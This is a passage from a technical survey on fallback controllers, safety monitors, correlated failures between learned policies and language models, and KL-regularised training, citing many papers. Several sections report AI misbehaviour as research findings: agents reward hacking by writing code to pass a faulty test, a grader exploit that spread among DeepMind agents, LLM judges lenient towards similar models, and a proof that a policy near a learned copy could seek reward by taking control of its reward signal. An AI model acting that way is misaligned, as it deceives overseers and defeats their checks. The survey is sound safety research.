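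Imagine a car that moves forward one cell per step around a circular track with 1,000 cells, one of which has an open drain. Only one cell leads into the drain on the next step, so 99.9% of states look safe, but the car falls in within one lap wherever it starts.

*Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019) calls a set ε almost-invariant if at most a fraction ε of its states lead out of it in one step. The track meets this definition with ε = 0.1%. Multiplying ε by the number of steps doesn't generally give a valid bound on the chance of leaving over several steps, because after the first step the states may no longer follow the distribution the engineer sampled from.

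Lin and Bansal avoid this problem by testing whole trajectories. A starting state counts as safe only if the learned fallback avoids failure for the entire horizon. On the track, 10% of starting states would count as unsafe over a horizon of 100 steps, and all of them would over a full lap. The bound therefore includes any movement towards the bad states within the horizon.

The guarantee doesn't cover times after the horizon. Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that for many systems the value function stops changing once the horizon is long enough, because a controller that has had time to steer away from danger rarely benefits from more. Five seconds was enough for their race car. This is a good reason to choose a long horizon, but it doesn't prove that a learned fallback stays safe afterwards. That would require each run to end in a set where a proven controller can take over.

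The bound also assumes that the fallback starts from a random state in the learned set, but the switch calls it near the set's edge, so the mismatch described in the fifth section applies here too. The learned value determines where the switch acts, so the engineer can find those edge states in advance and draw test states from them. However, the main policy may still tend to reach the worst of them.

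*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also certifies a whole horizon, but for a system whose equations are unknown. It learns a model of the system and uses conformal prediction to allow for the model's errors.

#### Finding every bad region

We might hope to find the remaining bad states by sampling more. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied how many simulated runs it takes to locate every part of the set that a system can reach after a time *T*. An estimate may miss only a tiny share of the probability and still leave out a region far from the rest. To be accurate to within a distance *r* everywhere, the required number of runs grows in proportion to

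(*e*ᴸᵀ / *r*)ⁿ,

up to logarithmic factors, where *n* is the number of state variables and *L* limits how fast nearby trajectories can separate. Liu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method based on independent random runs can do substantially better.

Suppose *LT* is 1 and *r* is a tenth of the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states. Their lower bound for 99% confidence is then about 4,900 runs with three state variables and 31 billion with nine. In their robot arm experiments, choosing the starting states adversarially reduced the number of samples needed, but it still grew with the dimension in much the same way.

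Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) replace sampling with a logical solver in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*. The solver bounds how far a learned value function departs from the reachability equation anywhere in the region, and they retrain the network on any counterexamples it finds. This gives a deterministic error bound, which would support the original induction if the designer subtracted it from the learned value.

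### Calibrating the trigger

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers robots that use a neural network to process camera images, which may fail in unfamiliar conditions. The fallback uses only measurements that remain reliable, such as speed. The design ensures the fallback is always available and calibrates the detector that triggers it.

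The designer first chooses a *recovery set*, in which a simple policy can keep the robot safe without the camera. For a drone, this might be every landed state away from the road. At each step, MPC computes a normal plan that uses the camera and a fallback plan that doesn't, both starting with the same action. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set despite any permitted disturbance and any camera error within a chosen limit. If the detector raises an alarm, the robot follows the fallback plan from the previous step. The fallback plan resembles the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, but it also allows for the loss of a sensor.

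Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if the camera error is within its limit at every step before the alarm. The false-safe error in this design is therefore an alarm that comes after the camera error has exceeded that limit.

To calibrate the detector, they record complete trips together with the robot's true state. From each trip with a camera fault, they keep only the anomaly score from when the error first exceeded the limit. Scores from the same trip depend on each other, so taking one per trip keeps the calibration scores independent. With 99 recorded faults, for example, they can set the alarm to go off when the current score reaches the tenth-lowest recorded score. A new fault's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is too low to raise the alarm in at most 10% of cases.

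In general, the probability that a fault goes undetected is at most

α + 1/(*m* + 1) + *TV*,

where α is the chosen risk and *m* is the number of recorded faults. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones. If a new kind of weather caused 10% of the faults, this term could add up to ten percentage points. The same expression limits the probability that the robot violates a constraint at any time during a trip. Like other conformal bounds, it is an average over possible calibration samples.

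*TV* is zero if the environments come from the same distribution and the robot collected its data under the same controller, with an alarm that used the true state. A total risk of 5% then requires at least 19 recorded faults, and a risk of 1% requires 99. If only one trip in ten has a fault, recording 99 takes about 990 trips.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained its camera network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but some of the trips included rain, snow or darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the detector on 100 trips and tested it on 900 others. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every risk level, and false alarms were close to zero for risks as low as 5%. At a risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the trips where the fallback stopped the aircraft,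 it would have failed otherwise.

In a separate drone simulation with a perfect detector, one controller looked for a fallback plan only after the camera had failed, and it crashed onto the road below. The paper's fallback-safe controller slowed down and crossed the road only once it had a plan for landing on the other side.

These results support the calibration, but they depend on the remaining sensors being accurate. The robot also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends the task.

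### Letting the trusted layer use a learned output

Safety standards usually keep the outputs of unverified networks out of the trusted part of a system. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines when an exception is possible.

They build on Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars. A learned system drives, while a simple laser-based detector looks for obstacles that the learned system has missed. If it finds one, the car brakes to a stop. A geometric proof shows which obstacles the detector will always find, depending on their height and distance. But the detector doesn't know where the lanes are, so the car often stops for obstacles that aren't in its way.

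In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer also uses the learned lane detector, so a learned output helps decide when the fallback acts. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

The designer draws a graph of which functions depend on which others. The safety layer may use a learned function only if no path in the graph leads from that function to the protected one, or the other way. If obstacle detection is the protected function, the safety layer may use lane detection because neither depends on the other. It may not use an image-processing step that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault there could cause errors in both the obstacle detector and the safety layer.

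If obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, the original guarantee still holds. If both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane fault has a 50% chance of causing unsafe driving directly and a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. Suppose also that an unprotected obstacle fault has a 50% chance of causing unsafe driving. With both faults present, the risk of unsafe driving is 50% under Perception Simplex, 62.5% under Synergistic Simplex and 75% without a safety layer.

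Bansal and colleagues argue that this case was never covered, because a car with faulty lane detection may drift into oncoming traffic anyway. They compare assuming correct lane detection to the usual assumption that the brakes work. The comparison seems too generous, because engineers can test brakes against a physical specification, whereas the lane estimates in the experiments came from the same end-to-end network as the obstacle detections. The graph rule allows two functions to share a sensor or part of a network, so one fault could still disable both.

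In the driving simulator CARLA, they made the learned system miss a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times per scenario.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in nearby lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design collided when the obstacle was in the nearby lane. Lane information greatly reduced unnecessary stops, but all the runs assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles, so they don't show what happens when the lane detector is wrong.

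When the safety layer rejects an action, it can also send the obstacle's location back to the main policy, which then plans again. The car carries out the new plan only if the safety layer verifies it and otherwise brakes as before, so this feedback doesn't require any trust in the main policy. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane.

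## Does adding a learned fallback multiply reliability?

Suppose the main policy fails on 1% of inputs and a learned fallback also fails on 1%. If the switch catches every failure of the main policy, the system fails only on inputs where both fail. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%, so two mediocre networks would be enough for a very reliable system.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the main policy and the fallback is correct only if they fail independently, meaning that the fallback is no more likely than usual to fail on inputs where the main policy fails. Two networks trained in similar ways for the same task are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, fog that hides a pedestrian from one camera-based network will probably hide the pedestrian from another.

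### The joint failure probability

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two failure rates and ρ the correlation between the failures. (This ρ has nothing to do with the contraction factor in the second section.) The probability that both fail on the same input is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ).

This follows from the definition of correlation. If each policy scores 1 on inputs where it fails and 0 elsewhere, the covariance of the two scores is the joint failure probability minus *p*₁*p*₂. The score of a policy with failure probability *p* has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, and rearranging gives the formula.

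If both failure rates are 1% and ρ is 0.3, the joint probability is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307, or about 0.31%. This is about 31 times what it would be if the failures were independent. The fallback fails on only 1% of all inputs but on 31% of those where the main policy has failed, which are the ones that matter. Correlated failure is one way the handover distribution can be harder than the test distribution.

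| Correlation ρ | Both fail, if each fails on 1% | Both fail, if each fails on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 0.030% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 0.050% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |

Making both policies ten times more reliable makes the system a hundred times more reliable if their failures are uncorrelated, but only about ten times more reliable if the failures have a fixed correlation of 0.1 or more.

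### Programs written independently

The idea that a backup multiplies reliability comes from hardware, where parts wear out independently and a spare can greatly increase reliability. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't immediately follow for design faults in software. Two copies of a program contain the same bugs. Engineers therefore proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote.

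In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, thoroughly tested program.

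Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The correlation varied greatly between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8, but version 8 would have correctly handled about two-thirds of the inputs on which version 20 failed. Versions 3 and 12 failed together once, as expected if their failures were independent.

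About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson blame the programmers' poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. In that case, each program becomes more reliable while the remaining failures become more correlated.

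Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs written in different languages and by different agents shared bugs, many of them involving hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

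### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had explained mathematically why separate development doesn't produce independent failures. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. Two teams that never communicate each have this probability of failing on *x*, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure probability is

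average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both models fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty raises the probability of joint failure above that figure.

For example, suppose that 3.3% of inputs are hard, that a typical program fails on 31% of those, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on about 1% of all inputs, and two programs fail together on about 0.31%. This is the same result as with a correlation of 0.3, although neither team copied from the other.

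Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, where an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The joint failure probability is *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance of the two difficulty functions. This covariance can be zero or negative. Darkness, for instance, is hard for a camera but not for a laser scanner. The engineer has to know the covariance, and testing each policy separately does not measure it.

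### A backup that may be perfect

Multiplication is justified in one important case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the argument from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The system's main channel is a program of about 100,000 lines, which nobody could plausibly claim is perfect. Its second channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel can shut down the reactor.

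They call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it operates. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The system fails on an input only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex channel does.
3. Whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on the input. A failure of the complex channel on one input therefore gives no information about it, and the two probabilities multiply.

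The result is

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

The second factor is the probability that the development process has produced a channel with any critical fault, rather than a failure rate. Failure rates don't multiply this way because both channels' failures depend on the same input, and a failure of one is evidence that the input is hard.

In practice, assessors don't know either probability exactly, and the same mistake may affect both estimates. For example, if engineers have misunderstood what the system must do, both channels may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for common causes. If the complex channel has a failure rate of 10⁻³, the simple one has an imperfection probability of 10⁻², and *C* is 10⁻⁵, the system's failure probability is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of that comes from *C*. Reducing the other two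 numbers to 10⁻⁴ each would lower their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would remain just above 10⁻⁵.

An incident in 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a backup. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks, and the one it rated healthier could not send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored that device unless both computers had failed. Wrongly treating a faulty computer as healthy therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning.

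Another approach uses confidence levels to avoid estimating *C*. An assessor who is 95% confident that the complex channel's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that the simple channel's imperfection probability is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the theory to a "quasi-perfect" channel, as good as perfect in practice.

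#### Why a trained network ordinarily doesn't qualify

This argument applies to a verified controller. A few lines of control law with a checked proof may well be perfect, and the remaining doubt is about the specification, the model and the proof tools. Littlewood and Rushby consider imperfection probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel.

A trained network usually has known failures. Lin and Bansal's fallback for three cars failed in 731 of 3.7 million runs. That rate is very low, but because the network has failed at all, the probability that it is imperfect is 1. The bound on the system's failure rate then equals the main policy's failure rate, so adding the fallback does not lower the bound.

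A clean test record is also weak evidence that a network never fails. A network that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 95.5% chance of passing 459 tests, so passing them barely distinguishes it from a perfect one. The engineer needs some other reason to believe that no failures exist.

The designs in earlier sections offer two such reasons. If a network has a proven error bound at every state, its imperfection probability is the chance that the proof rests on a false premise, such as a wrong estimate of the Lipschitz constant. With a run-time check, the checker is the component that may be perfect, and the fallback network can be arbitrarily unreliable. An inaccurate model would cause errors in both the planner and the checker, so that risk belongs in *C*.

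### Correlated errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be one third, because each question has three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the Helm regression, two models of average accuracy from different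 companies agree on 60% of their shared errors, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%.

These percentages only cover questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't values of ρ. They matter most for a switch that compares the two models' answers, because it can raise an alarm when the wrong answers differ but not when they match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what such similarity does to a model that judges other models. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by both being right. It is

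(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the chance level is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. CAPA also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer and treats two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%). A judge that controls the switch to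 a fallback would be most lenient towards a main policy that tends to make the same mistakes as the judge.

They then compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, leaving out pairs from the same developer. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The study covers multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish the cause of the correlation, but it suggests that upgrading the fallback to a more capable model may make its mistakes more correlated with the main policy's.

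#### The correlation in newer models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured ρ itself for 15 current models. It averaged 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Models from the same provider were somewhat more correlated, at 0.53 and 0.40. Two policies that each fail on 1% of inputs would fail together on 0.47% of inputs if ρ were 0.46, and on 0.39% if it were 0.38. Both averages are above the 0.3 in the first example, so that figure was not especially pessimistic. But even the best models were wrong on 8% of the questions in the easier tests and 15% in the harder one, and the correlation may be different for rarer failures.

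The failure rates and ρ determine the joint failure probability exactly only when there are two policies. Suppose each of three policies fails on half of all inputs and each pair fails together on a quarter. All three may then fail together on a quarter of the inputs or on none. Chen therefore counted joint failures directly, with 67 models and 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Adding more fallbacks of the same kind can't help with those problems.

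Repeated answers from a single model don't help with such problems either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities. Random variation was practically independent between two answers from the same model, so averaging removes it. But averaging can't remove errors that all the answers share, and the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 by robust measures. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

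### How models come to share failures

Buying the main policy and the fallback from different companies gives weak assurance of independence, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). Companies train on overlapping public data, start from common base models and evaluate on the same tests. Outsiders may not know that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, but the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

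*Distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs, links their failures more directly. A small fallback that learns from the main policy will copy some of its mistakes. If it copies 80% of them and the main policy fails on 1% of inputs, both fail on at least 0.8% of inputs. Testing the fallback by its agreement with the main policy would count every copied mistake as a success. A fallback that imitates a separate MPC controller avoids this link, but if both models were trained in the same simulator, an error in the simulator can still cause both to fail.

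Shared inputs have a similar effect, which is why Bansal and colleagues bar the safety layer from using an output that the obstacle detector also depends on. Suppose a fault in that output has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, and a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing unsafe driving if the safety layer doesn't intervene. When both the output and the obstacle detector are faulty, the risk of unsafe driving is 25%, whereas it would be zero if the safety layer didn't use that output.

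#### Influence while the system runs

Two models can also start to fail together because they receive the same instructions or because one sees what the other does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could submit correct code and fail that test, report the test, or break the rules by writing code just to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round when they worked in teams that shared a record of accepted work.

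The record was still empty in that round, so the agents couldn't have copied each other. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A shared instruction can therefore be a common cause by itself.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw a cheat spread from one agent to others in a group of 100 working on 71 mathematics problems. After the agents had solved 37 problems correctly, one agent found a way to fool the program that graded the proofs. The method spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the grader to accept proofs for the other 34 problems.

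Separate tests of the main policy and the fallback would miss this kind of correlation. If the fallback can read the main policy's messages or a shared memory, the engineer has to test the two together or remove the connection.

### What a correlated fallback is still worth

A second policy still helps when its failures are correlated with the main policy's. If each policy fails 1% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the fallback prevents 69% of the main policy's failures. Knight and Leveson don't conclude from their result that N-version programming fails to work, only that it may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

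The agent-written programs support this. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group vote. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models brought less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt.

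Choosing a fallback whose failures are less correlated with the primary model's can therefore lower the joint failure rate more than choosing a more accurate fallback. In the example, halving the fallback's failure rate to 0.5% while keeping the correlation at 0.3 lowers the joint failure rate from 0.31% to 0.22%. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 while keeping the fallback's failure rate at 1% lowers it to 0.11%.

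The benefit also depends on how well the switch chooses between the main policy and the fallback. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of questions. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. In the example with 1% failure rates, a switch that misses a tenth of the main policy's failures leaves a system failure rate of at least 0.1%, even with a perfect fallback.

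### Counting joint failures

The most direct way to find the joint failure rate is to run both policies on the same inputs and count how often both fail, which doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The binomial formula from the section on random testing then gives an upper limit on the rate. To certify a joint failure rate of at most 0.01% with 99% confidence, the engineer needs about 46,000 inputs without a joint failure.

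The engineer can save work by running the fallback only on inputs where the main policy has failed, much like the test on real handovers. If the fallback handles 459 such inputs correctly and the main policy's failure rate is known to be 1%, the engineer has established the joint failure rate of 0.01% that they had only assumed when multiplying. Collecting the 459 failures still takes about 46,000 runs of the main policy.

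Both tests need a reliable way to recognise failure. Knight and Leveson point out that testing two programs against each other and treating agreement as correctness, as some engineers proposed, relies on identical errors being rare. A language model that grades the results has the same weakness if its errors correlate with those of the models under test. Wrong answer keys instead create false failures, because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of its items as possible label errors, though removing them changed the models' average error only slightly.

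If several models serve as judges, the engineer can also measure how much independent evidence they provide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) computes the correlation between the judges' errors on questions with trusted answers and converts it into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the standard formula is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.46, fifteen judges count as about two independent ones, and adding more judges would never raise that number above 2.2.

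Direct counting becomes impractical when the main policy rarely fails. If it fails once in a million inputs, collecting 459 failures takes about 459 million inputs. The engineer can provoke failures with difficult inputs, but the fallback may succeed at a different rate on those failures than on the ones that occur in operation.

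## What survives when a policy is kept close to a learned copy of a trusted one?

Every design so far needs a point when the fallback takes over. For a system that writes text or code, that point can be hard to recognise, and developers often use a trusted policy differently. They train the main policy to earn a high reward but penalise it for departing from a policy they trust, such as the behaviour of careful people. The guarantee is then relative to the trusted policy. If careful people almost never do something, the main policy should rarely do it either, but it could still cause harm that those people often cause.

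Nobody has a formula for the behavior of careful people, so developers train a network to imitate recordings of it and keep the main policy close to that network, called the *base policy*. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a main policy can stay close to such a copy and still do things that the people the copy imitates would never do.

### How KL divergence limits unlikely actions

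The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appeared in the PAC-Bayes bound. If π(*a*) is the probability that the main policy chooses action *a*, and β(*a*) is the base policy's probability, then

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) · ln( π(*a*) / β(*a*) ).

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the main policy and the base policy give to the same action. It is the natural logarithm of the main policy's probability divided by the base policy's, averaged over the actions that the main policy chooses, and is measured in nats. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the main policy ever takes an action that the base policy never takes.

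Suppose that the base policy takes some harmful action with probability *b* and the main policy takes it with probability *p*. Lumping all the other actions together can't increase the divergence, so

*p* · ln(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) · ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)) ≤ KL(π‖β).

Solving for *p* gives the highest probability that the main policy can give to the harmful action.

| Probability under the base policy | Limit at 0.01 nats | Limit at 1 nat | Limit at 10 nats |
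|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 5.9% | 52% |

A divergence of 0.01 nats keeps all three actions unlikely. At 1 nat, an action with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy can have a 6% chance under the new one. Divergence also adds up over a sequence of actions, so 0.01 nats per word comes to 10 nats over a 1,000-word reply. A finite divergence rules out only actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

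### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits rare actions much more tightly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, using the base policy's probabilities. It imitates the base policy when *q* = 1, and as *q* approaches zero, it picks the most rewarding action that the base policy might take.

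No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base policy, as Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves. If *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of action *a* and *c*(*a*) is the action's cost, which can't be negative, then

Σ *Q*(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ β(*a*) · *c*(*a*).

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the base policy's expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know the costs. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way. The bound has the same form as Γ · ε for handovers, except that the designer sets the factor by choosing *q*.

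A quantilizer with *q* = 1% has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base policy. If the base policy takes an action with probability one in a billion, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most one in ten million. Another policy with the same divergence could take that action 25% of the time. This is possible because KL divergence limits only the average log ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while the quantilizer limits the ratio for every action.

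Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if unmeasured benefits can be arbitrarily large. The base policy may then look harmless on average only because rare, very good actions balance rare, very bad ones, and the top fraction may contain only the bad ones. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly at repeated choices. Picking from the top 10% separately at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. Lowering *q* seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

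Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to fall over. Quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, with *q* = 1%.

These quantilizers learned from recordings, so they only approximated the ones in the theorem, and Carey notes that they may not meet its guarantee. A quantilizer can also amplify the mistakes of a learned base policy. If people never take some action but the learned policy takes it 0.01% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% may take it 1% of the time.

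### A coin that never lands heads

Mistakes of this kind can make the divergence from the copy completely uninformative about the divergence from the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin. Suppose that the trusted policy always lands tails, and that the copy lands heads 1% of the time. The main policy behaves exactly like the copy. The divergences are then:

- KL(main‖copy) = 0, because the two are identical.
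- KL(trusted‖copy) = ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats.
- KL(main‖trusted) is infinite, because it contains the term 0.01 · ln(0.01/0).

The copy is very close to both policies, yet the main policy sometimes lands heads, which the trusted policy never does. Making the copy more accurate doesn't prevent this unless its probability of heads reaches exactly zero. If heads also earns a high reward, training can make it much more frequent. With an allowance of 1 nat relative to the copy, the main policy may land heads 36% of the time.

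Imitation training controls the KL divergence in the wrong direction for the safety claim. It adjusts the copy to give high probability to the recorded actions, which amounts to minimising KL(trusted‖copy). The penalty is very large if the copy rules out something people actually do, but only 0.01 nats if it gives 1% of its probability to actions people never take. The safety claim depends on KL(main‖trusted), where those actions count most. Imitation training also measures the copy only in situations that the recordings contain, the same mismatch that lets imitation errors compound.

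### What the copy does in an unprecedented situation

A coin has only one situation, but in a richer world the copy also has to guess what people would do in situations that never occurred in the recordings. Cohen and colleagues study this with an idealised imitator that has unlimited computing power and uses *Solomonoff induction*. It treats every computer program as a possible description of how people behave and gives a program of *n* bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the recorded actions and averages their predictions.

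Suppose that an event *E* now happens for the first time. The theorem says that some policy with nearly the highest possible reward is close to the copy from then on. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that describes how people behave. Write a second program that is identical until *E* happens and then searches for a policy that earns more than a chosen amount of reward and follows it.
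2. The second program is longer than the first by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the reward, the event *E*, a number that tells the search when to stop, and a little fixed code. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first program.
3. Until *E* happens, both programs make the same predictions. No recording can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
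4. This is true of every program, so the altered programs together hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. They all predict that people will now pursue the reward.
5. The copy therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The divergence of this policy from the copy is at most Δ bits, or 0.69 · Δ nats.

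If Δ were 100 bits, the main policy could pursue its reward in all its remaining actions with a total divergence from the copy of 69 nats. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.0001 nats per action. The main policy can also match the copy exactly until something unprecedented happens, and then use all of the permitted divergence.

More recordings hardly help, because their number doesn't appear in the bound. They only make simple unprecedented events harder to find, since more events have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, the arrival of step one trillion takes only a few words to describe and can't have happened before. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite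 enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want and that a policy can get close to the maximum reward only in dangerous ways, such as taking control of the reward signal. Their theorem shows that such a policy fits within the allowance, but training may not find it. No real network performs Solomonoff induction, and nobody knows Δ for a real system. The number that stops the search may take many bits to write down, unless the policy gets somewhat less reward. A tight enough limit on the total divergence could therefore still work.

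Step 3 depends least on the idealisation. If two descriptions of human behaviour differ only in situations nobody has recorded, they fit the recordings equally well, whatever kind of learner compares them. Simchowitz and colleagues relied on a similar ambiguity in their proof about continuous actions.

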